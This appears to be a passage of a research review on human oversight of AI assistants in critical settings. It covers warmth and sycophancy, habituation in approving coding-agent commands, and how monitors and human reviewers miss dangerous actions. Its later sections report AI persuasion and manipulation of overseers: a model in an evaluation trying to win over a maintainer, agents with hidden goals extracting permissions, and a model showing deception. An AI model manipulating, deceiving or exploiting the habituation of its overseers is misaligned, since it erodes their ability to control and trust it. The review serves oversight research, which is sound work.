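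Warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy, even where the chatbot was wrong, but the study could have missed an effect on how much people checked. Each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The analysis also adjusted for trust and for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants reported both after seeing its answers, so the adjustment may have hidden or distorted part of the effect of tone.

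The same researchers then tested tone in a dispute between an AI assistant and human experts (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026, *Personalized to Persuade*). In the study, 407 people read about a fictional city that planned a new flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After they talked with an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

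The assistant had the same counterarguments for everyone. Its tone was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't tailor its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the reduction about 7 points smaller (a standardised effect of −0.150, p = 0.031), and tailoring alone had a similar effect (−0.148, p = 0.033). When the assistant was both warm and tailored, a positive interaction (0.203, p = 0.017) offset most of the two effects. That assistant reduced confidence by about 4 points less than the neutral, untailored one, a difference that chance could explain.

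Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed decisions. Their standardised effects were −0.042 and −0.011, both well within what chance would produce. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it went on to approve it.

The effects on confidence are also fragile. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a standardised effect of 0.20, but the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were both smaller. Neither effect remained significant when the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the replies. However, warmth and tailoring had changed both length and readability, so the adjustment may have removed part of a real effect.

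### Why the two results differ

Both experiments relied on praise and emojis to create warmth, so the method explains little of the difference. But the same emojis may have had different effects. Cheerfulness suits a quiz, but Yazan and colleagues suggest it could make an adviser on flood risk look less competent.

The choice of measure probably explains more. Warmth appeared to backfire only on confidence in the human experts, and the quiz had no equivalent measure. The two experiments share one outcome, whether people went along with the AI. The quiz found a possible increase and the budget experiment found no detectable change, but both margins of error include a small increase and no increase, so the results conflict less than they first appear to.

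The tasks also differed. Quiz participants earned a small bonus for right answers and could find sources that contradicted the chatbot. The flood budget task had no right answer and no consequences for participants. Yazan and colleagues think warmth may matter mostly when people are unsure, and that people with nothing at stake may not have cared enough to feel unsure. Neither experiment closely matches the situation of an operator with an unfamiliar fault, who has a right answer to find, like the quiz participants, but is dealing with a serious matter, like the people judging the flood budget.

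Both experiments tested a limited range of tone. On seven-point scales, participants rated even the neutral chatbots above the midpoint for warmth, at 4.78 in the quiz and 4.49 in the budget experiment. The experiments therefore compared fairly warm chatbots with warmer ones, and neither shows what a flat, template-like style would do. They also didn't fully test rapport, since a greeting and some praise in a short session are very different from months of shared night shifts.

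For designers of control-room assistants, the most important figure from the budget experiment may be how many people changed their decision regardless of tone. The experiment had no group without the assistant, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. But the changes were so one-sided that the assistant's arguments probably caused most of them, and removing the emojis and praise would have left those arguments in place.

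### Warmth and the system's own accuracy

An operator who checks as carefully as before will still let more errors through if the system makes more of them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a model to be warmer can lead it to make more errors. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten to be warmer without changing the content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They compared each warm model with its original on factual and medical questions.

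The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on general trivia to 8.6 points on medical exam questions. When the user included a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the gap grew to 11 points. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes.

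Operators often have their own theory about what caused a fault. If an engineer writes that the cause is probably the same valve as last time, a sycophantic assistant may agree, and the engineer may then treat its agreement as independent confirmation.

A warm system could do harm even if the operator checked it just as carefully. Suppose the system in the earlier example, which gave 10 wrong recommendations in 100, gave 17 after warmth training. An operator who still accepted 70% of the wrong ones would let about 12 through instead of 7. These figures are illustrative, because exam questions are a poor guide to how often a plant assistant would fail.

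Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining would have had the same result. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models did about as well as the originals or better. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge. A buyer who looked only at such tests would probably miss the problem.

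Developers can also instruct a model to be warm instead of retraining it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, this had smaller and less consistent effects than retraining, but two models still lost up to 12 and 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on a similar collection of conversations but left the chatbots' replies unchanged. On many tests, the models' scores fell about as much as they did after training on warm replies, and sometimes more. One Llama model, for example, lost nine points on a test of common misconceptions whether or not the replies were warm. The researchers attribute the drop to "distribution shift," meaning that the training conversations were so unlike the test questions that the models got worse at answering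 those questions.

Their results are hard to reconcile with those for the cold models, which went through similar training and lost little or nothing. Model size may partly explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were all fairly large, while at least two of the three models that Shi and colleagues trained were small, with about 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations. Small models that get more retraining may forget more, whatever the tone. Training on cold, concise replies may also prepare a model better for factual questions than training on ordinary chatbot replies.

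Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments suggests that tone does matter. They trained models on two sets of answers to the same 4,803 prompts. One set was warm throughout, while the other was warm only for emotional support and direct, firm or professional elsewhere. All three uniformly warm models scored lower than their counterparts, by between 7 and 29 points, on a 125-question test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. An operator who depends on a model's reports has a serious problem if the model states something other than what it believes.

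Both papers are therefore compatible with giving a critical system a professional tone. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the clearest benefit of uniform warmth was higher scores for empathy in counselling, and a troubleshooting assistant rarely needs that kind of empathy. They also found that retraining a model on chat records can damage it even if nobody tries to make it friendlier. A plant that retrains a model on its own conversations should test it again, including with questions that contain an operator's mistaken guess.

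### Tests with trained operators

*AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) describes a trial in which a voice assistant guided expert operators at a pharmaceutical manufacturer through maintenance tasks, using one of two personas. The first spoke like an experienced colleague and offered encouragement such as "You're doing great." The second spoke as if it were the machine being maintained and gave short, direct instructions.

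Reported trust, workload and usability did not differ significantly between the two personas, and neither persona caused anyone to fail a task. In their comments, operators described the colleague persona as friendly and supportive, and the machine persona as cold or even aggressive. They also seemed to second-guess the machine persona more, and one operator became angry with it and then "defiant." Vasiliu and Guarese suggest that a little less friendliness might prompt people to stop and think.

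The trial can't confirm this possibility. Its tasks were short and its instructions predefined, so it didn't measure whether operators would catch a wrong instruction. Second-guessing is also useful only if operators mainly question bad advice. An operator who defies a correct instruction out of irritation is relying on the system too little. Some operators said that the machine's faster pace left them little time to reflect, which could easily make them check less.

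The trial also included an informal test of compliance. Before each task, the researchers gave the operator a "secure password" without saying whether to keep it from the assistant, which later asked for it. Nearly all the operators said it aloud. Vasiliu and Guarese think this may have been due more to trust in a tool the company had endorsed than to either persona. The password protected nothing outside the experiment, and sharing it may have looked like part of the task, so the result is only suggestive. If their interpretation is right, an employer's approval could make people less cautious before the assistant has said anything friendly.

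Trained operators might be harder to mislead than the public. They know the equipment, are accountable for their decisions and often have procedures that require an independent check. The participants in the loan study were less accurate than the AI they were judging, but an experienced engineer may know a particular pump better than any assistant.

But the quiz gives some reason not to rely on experience alone. People who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. Feeling familiar with a topic isn't the same as expertise, but operators can feel familiar with a fault that only resembles one they have seen before.

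Knowing about AI doesn't reliably protect people either. In the quiz, participants who rated their knowledge of chatbots and AI more highly did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the budget experiment, people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they reported less trust in its competence.

Errors were also far more common in the loan task and the quiz than they should be at work, so participants often had reason to doubt the answers. An operator whose assistant is nearly always right rarely has such a reason, and may work with it for months before its first serious mistake.

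## What happens to scrutiny as people get used to an agent?

People tend to check a reliable system less as they get used to it, which makes them less likely to catch its rare failures. Decades of research on automation support this. A large 2026 experiment on an AI agent (a system that can take actions as well as give answers) is consistent with it, although most participants missed the danger even early on. Data from everyday use are harder to interpret, because someone who stops approving every step may be watching the agent in other ways.

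Quick feedback about whether the system was right helps people stop relying on a bad one. But it also seems to make them more likely to accept a good system's first serious mistake. Nearly all of this research is about familiarity with a system rather than rapport with it.

### Complacency and habituation

Researchers who study how people work with machines call insufficient monitoring of automation "complacency". According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. They may miss a failure, respond too late or act on a false signal. An operator who checks too rarely but has been lucky so far doesn't meet the third condition, so complacency is hard to identify before something goes wrong.

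Scrutiny declines largely because other tasks compete for the operator's attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task. A busy operator has to neglect something, and the obvious choice is the task that has run well by itself for months.

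Suppose a system makes 20 recommendations per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, so the operator sees a wrong one about every 50 shifts. If a proper check takes five minutes, finding each error takes about 83 hours of checking. That time is well spent if the error could wreck a turbine. But on any one shift, skipping the checks saves 100 minutes and does no harm 98% of the time, so the operator is repeatedly rewarded for not checking.

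Experiments fit this reasoning. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) reports that operators tend to underestimate the chance of error in systems that fail only once in 10 million hours. A working life is about 80,000 hours, so most of these operators will never see a failure. Researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices.

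A more reliable system can be safer even if its operators become complacent. If a system makes ten errors in 1,000 recommendations and the operator catches half, five get through. If a better system makes only one error and the operator has a 5% chance of catching it, about one gets through, even though the operator's check now contributes almost nothing.

This reassurance applies only to ordinary mistakes. If the system has aims of its own, or an outsider is speaking through it, the operator's check may be one of the few safeguards left, even though it has seemed pointless for months.

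Habituation is a related process in which scrutiny declines through repetition. It differs from complacency, or trusting the system too much, because a habituated operator may distrust the system and still press "approve" by reflex. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had grown less careful over time. They clicked through prompts they recognised, and when in a hurry they sometimes didn't review the agent's work at all. The paper argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Warning operators that a system is less reliable than they think might therefore reduce complacency without stopping reflexive approval.

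### A dangerous command among routine requests

Coding agents are useful for studying habituation because many ask the user to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes an experiment on this kind of approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They approved or rejected an agent's requests in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

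Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Testers would have approved about 83 of 100 dangerous commands early in a session and 95 late in it. The increase looks like habituation, but repetition within the session can explain only a small part of the failure, since most were approved even early on. Some testers may already have been used to clicking through prompts in their ordinary work, and others may never have read the requests.

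Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, fast clickers may have been more common among testers who had already seen 50 prompts. The rate would then have fallen even if nobody became less careful.

The 13.6% figure could be too low or too high for a control room because the test setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects, had little to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. They may therefore have been less careful than a control-room operator, who knows that mistakes can damage real equipment. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

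Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode," in which a separate automated classifier screens the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during the session. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) broadly accepted the argument about human review, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real." But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

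Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, by a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures. People and software tended to miss the same commands: the testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Even so, Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Many of a critical AI system's actions would be at least as serious. The advice makes sense only if these reviewers have more time, better information and fewer requests than the testers had.

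### Why users reject plans more often than commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users examine plans more closely, which is plausible, but the rates could differ for other reasons. Most commands are probably safe, so even a careful user might reject very few. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they found a danger.

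Plans also give users more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that requests to approve a single command, often shown as one raw line, usually give users the least information, while abstract plans and previews of file changes give them the most.

A command can look harmless even to someone who reads it carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code in the script. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some reports in both groups. More vigilance would have done little about the uninformative prompts.

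Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 3% figure therefore covers only the requests that users still saw.

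Some evidence suggests that people approve harmful actions in real work too. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and differences between the users or tasks in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

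Operators give these approvals by picking from fixed choices, so they can start clicking "approve" out of habit without ever chatting with the system. Banning small talk therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Asking for fewer, more informative approvals, such as approval of a whole plan, might help more.

### Less scrutiny or better-aimed scrutiny?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how oversight changes over months. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

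One reading is that scrutiny declines. Experienced users look at fewer individual actions, and the extra interruptions may be a side effect of this, since someone who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no and seldom needs to interrupt it. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Many interruptions were therefore not attempts to prevent a mistake.

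Anthropic favours the other reading, that users aim their scrutiny better. They learn which steps tend to go wrong, ignore the rest and intervene when it matters. An operator who reads three important requests closely may well be safer than one who glances at 300.

The number of interruptions is a poor measure of scrutiny, because both a rise and a fall can be interpreted as good. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as a good sign, but also treats a rise in interruptions among experienced users in general as a sign of active monitoring, and both interpretations could be right.

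Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. The product also required approval of each action by default at the time, so new users may not have chosen that style of oversight. The data on automatic approval cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, and such frequent users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

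Participants interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) deliberately adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But some also reduced their oversight without noticing it at the time, continuing to prompt and approve while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. The paper concludes that no single behaviour consistently indicated whether oversight was effective.

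Operators' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are catching faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the fault. An operator who checks only that every reading is within its normal range could likewise miss a sensor stuck at a normal value.

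The evidence doesn't show what share of the agent's harmful actions users stopped at each level of experience. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test it before release and often undo a mistake. An operator who waits to see the effect of a valve command may be too late to intervene.

Better-aimed scrutiny may not last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation," which is that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. An engineer may know where to look because of years spent doing the work by hand, but a successor who has only supervised the agent may never learn this.

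One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, however, and some of the evidence they cite comes from activities such as essay writing. Their paper supports concern about operators' skills but doesn't show how fast operators would lose them.

### Repeated advice, with and without feedback

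Many operators take advice as well as approve commands, and they may be able to learn from experience how good that advice is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in short text chats and could change their answers.

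The adviser was usually an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four chats, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Some experiments also had an adviser that was right half the time. In the fifth chat, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer.

The third experiment, with 420 students, is especially relevant to rare failures. Each participant's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser argued for the wrong answer there, so everyone it persuaded gave up a right answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each round, and others received no feedback. Half the groups had no chat and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

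The table shows how many participants accepted the wrong answer in the last round.

| Adviser's record in the first four rounds | Chat with feedback | Chat without feedback | Hint with feedback | Hint without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

When chat users got feedback, they followed the adviser with a good record far more often than the one with a bad record. Without feedback, they seemed to learn nothing useful about an adviser's reliability. The always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% of them and the always-right one 38%, a difference that chance could explain.

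After seeing the adviser proved right four times, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback. Jones and colleagues don't test this difference separately, but with roughly 50 people in each group it is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback showed participants how good the adviser had been on average, which seems to have made its first error more persuasive. Operators who regularly see their assistant proved right could be vulnerable in the same way.

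Participants also relied on the adviser heavily from the start. In the second experiment, they received no feedback and ended with a question they were unsure about. On that question, an adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, an always-wrong adviser still persuaded 61% on this kind of question, though participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

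### Chats, hints and human advisers

In the last round of the third experiment, 42% of participants accepted the wrong answer after a chat, compared with 17% after a hint. The chats contained arguments and the hints didn't, so it's unclear whether the back-and-forth mattered or only the arguments did. Giving some participants a written argument they couldn't reply to would have separated the two.

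A good record made hints more persuasive too. On the main measure, the record's effect was not reliably larger in chats, although a secondary measure based on confidence gave a borderline result (p = 0.049). Chat was more persuasive overall, but there is no robust evidence that talking to the adviser built extra trust over the five rounds.

Chat also had an important advantage, because participants who heard the arguments could partly tell good advice from bad, while those who saw only hints apparently couldn't. In the first four rounds without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with participants, chat users accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Hint users accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Overreliance was therefore higher with chat, but underreliance was much lower.

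If right and wrong advice were equally common, chat users would make about 34 errors per 100 disagreements and hint users about 54. Chat would be better as long as accepting wrong advice was less than 3.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. In a plant, it could easily be more harmful than that. The case for chat would be stronger if the assistant were usually right. This comparison is exploratory.

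The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. The AI won agreement 83% of the time and the humans 65%. In first-round disagreements, before either had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%. Having a fully correct record instead of a half-correct one raised the AI's success rate in the last round from 55% to 90%. It raised the humans' rate only from 45% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

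These human advisers were a weak substitute for an experienced colleague. Many had to argue for an answer they hadn't chosen, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they were right, they often explained the answer badly. A shift supervisor who knows the equipment might benefit much more from a good record.

Jones and colleagues also found that the odds of persuasion were about 1.5 times as high when an AI adviser flattered the participant, and about 2.5 times as high when it did so in its opening message. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign advisers to flatter. Flattery may help, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for the older GPT-4.5. Similarly, the assistant's arguments in the flood-budget experiment remained persuasive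 when its warmth was removed.

In the same analysis, personal engagement, such as asking about the participant's life, had no reliable association with persuasion after correcting for the number of tactics tested. Longer conversations weren't more persuasive either. But advisers rarely used personal engagement, and chats in the first experiment averaged just over a minute, so small talk could still have a larger effect over months.

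Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting wrong advice about it. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking did somewhat better. Students' self-rated expertise is very different from an operator's training, but this result does not support the idea that knowing a subject is enough to resist wrong advice about it.

People can also notice that an adviser is unreliable without knowing why. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback on the always-wrong adviser thought that accidental error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to deceive. An operator in the same position might report a software fault when the system needed to be isolated and investigated.

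### Getting feedback at work

Jones and colleagues' participants learned the right answer immediately, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Operators seldom get such quick, reliable feedback. For example, an assistant might blame a vibration on a worn bearing when the real cause is a misaligned shaft. If a technician replaces the bearing and also realigns the shaft, the vibration stops, the wrong diagnosis looks correct, and the operator's trust in the assistant grows.

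Employers could give operators better feedback by comparing the assistant's advice with what inspections later find. They could also plant errors in that advice and tell operators afterwards whether they caught them. This would remind operators that a reliable system can fail, and would measure their scrutiny by how many errors they catch. Planted errors are safest in a simulator, but operators may be more alert there. In a working plant, someone would have to make sure that nobody acted on them.

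Planted errors would also need to resemble the dangerous ones. If they were all obvious misreadings of a gauge, operators might learn to spot those and still accept a well-argued false diagnosis. Feedback showing mostly successes could strengthen the trust that led participants to accept the good adviser's first error. A plant therefore shouldn't relax its checks on the most serious actions just because the system has done well on routine ones.

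### Separating familiarity from rapport

Anthropic's experiment and usage data measure familiarity with an agent, not rapport built through talk. Neither compares people who chat informally with an agent to people who don't. A tester who has clicked through 50 prompts may feel no ease or mutual understanding with the software. Jones and colleagues studied conversation, but only in five short chats about set questions in a single session.

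At work, familiarity and rapport usually grow together. After six months, an operator may have seen the system succeed thousands of times, fallen into a habit of approving its requests, and started joking with it on night shifts. If the operator now checks less, any of these could be the reason. Banning the jokes would help only if they contributed to the drop in checking.

No long-term study of trained operators seems to separate these causes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops where domain experts checked an AI's grading of tests, calls for long-term research on people who oversee AI regularly.

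A suitable study could give two groups of operators the same system for several months and let only one group, chosen at random, talk with it informally. Both groups would receive equally reliable advice, with the same planted errors. If one group caught 14% of these errors and the other 7%, researchers would need about 300 planted errors per group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Fifty operators per group, each given one planted error a month for six months, would provide about that many. The study would need to be larger if some operators were consistently more careful than others, so several facilities would probably have to take part.

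## Can an AI system manipulate the people who run it?

AI systems can change people's minds in text conversations, and now do so better than skilled human persuaders. There is much less evidence on whether they try to persuade people who have authority over them, although one model came close to doing so during a test in July 2026. The least studied question is whether informal talk adds to the risk. In the largest experiments, people's opinions changed most when the system supplied many factual claims, which it can do just as easily in conversation strictly about the task.

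Persuasion is any influence on what people believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "manipulation" only for persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. An assistant that uses good evidence to talk an operator out of a mistake is persuading without manipulating. Most of the large experiments measured both kinds of persuasion together.

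### What changes opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

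Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, the most of the eight strategies tested. Deep canvassing, a campaigning method that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, was probably the strategy closest to building rapport, and it did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

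The researchers gave some models the participant's earlier opinions and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party. This tailoring added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

Conversation made a larger difference. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. These conversations were about the political issue, so the advantage doesn't depend on small talk.

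The instruction to supply facts also made some models less accurate. In fact-checks, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. An assistant trying hard to win an operator's agreement might therefore give more reasons and get a larger share of them wrong.

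### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

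The table shows how far each group moved opinion on UK policies, in points on the 0 to 100 scale, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

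The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

This suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from the volume of information. Participants' ratings fit this explanation, although they don't rule out some role for rapport. Slowing and shortening the replies lowered ratings of argument strength by about 12 points and of feeling understood by about 7. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

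Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Operators will probably do better when the claims are about equipment they know, but their impression that a system is honest is still weak evidence of its honesty.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop is reassuring for elections but much less so for a control room, where the operator may approve an action within seconds of reading the argument for it.

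### From opinions to safety decisions

Safety decisions differ from political opinions. An operator's decision often has a right answer, which the operator can check against procedures and instruments. Someone rating a policy in an online survey has little reason to resist a good argument. An average shift of ten points also doesn't mean that one operator in ten would approve something they would otherwise have refused.

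Switching sides is a little closer to making a decision. Among people who first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

People also act on what AI tells them, at least when acting takes little effort. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

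The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. With so few data points, the true correlation could still be moderate. But giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and came last of the eight for signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

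The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. This may be the more worrying comparison for approvals, because an operator who has approved the last 200 requests is already inclined to approve the next one. The system may only have to keep that operator from checking the request.

The experiment closest to an operator's decision is much smaller. In Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues' *LLM Wardens* (2026), 120 people each worked through four scenarios with an AI assistant that had a hidden goal in half of them. In one scenario, a coding agent helping to build a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. In the others, the assistant pushed a weaker job candidate, a riskier business strategy or a fund with high fees. Without a safeguard, participants made the choice the assistant was pushing for 65.4% of the time.

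That figure overstates the effect of persuasion, because some people would have made the same choice anyway, and the study had no comparison group that decided without an assistant. The participants were also members of the public responding to invented situations. Even so, the result shows that an assistant with a hidden goal can often get permission it shouldn't have.

Results from one field may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, comparing the effect of talking to the model with that of reading one-sided information cards. The model's advantage over the cards was largest on investments, smaller on public policy and smallest on health. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may have made it less engaging on health, and that the health cards may have been unusually convincing. None of these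 experiments tested trained operators on decisions in their own field, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown.

### Do systems try it?

Nearly all the persuasive models in these experiments were told to persuade. An operator's assistant normally is not, so its ability to persuade matters only if something leads the system to use it.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation tried to win over the maintainer of an outside software project without being instructed to, and human vigilance stopped it. The maintainer had authority over the project but not over the model, so this was not quite an attempt to manipulate an overseer. AISI had deliberately made the test conditions permissive, and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere or when the model understood that its actions were real.

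The model's motive is the most relevant part for operators. AISI concluded that the model was trying to complete the task it had been set. If that is right, a system without long-standing aims of its own may still have a reason to mislead an operator when it needs their approval to finish its work and they might refuse.

Akbulut and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in their public policy experiment. They gave some models a hidden goal and told them not to deceive anyone, but did not tell them to manipulate. An AI grader judged that 8.8% of these models' replies contained a manipulative element, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 30.3% for models explicitly told to use such methods.

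*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that AISI has since built a test for this kind of behaviour using a simulated internet, and that GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive. The eight researchers surveyed for the paper disagreed widely about which settings are riskiest.

An employer can't learn much from never having caught its own system manipulating staff. If a plant reviews 1,000 conversations and finds no attempt at manipulation, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. Even that estimate assumes that reviewers would recognise every attempt and that the system behaves the same way when the stakes are higher.

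### Outsiders and prompt injection

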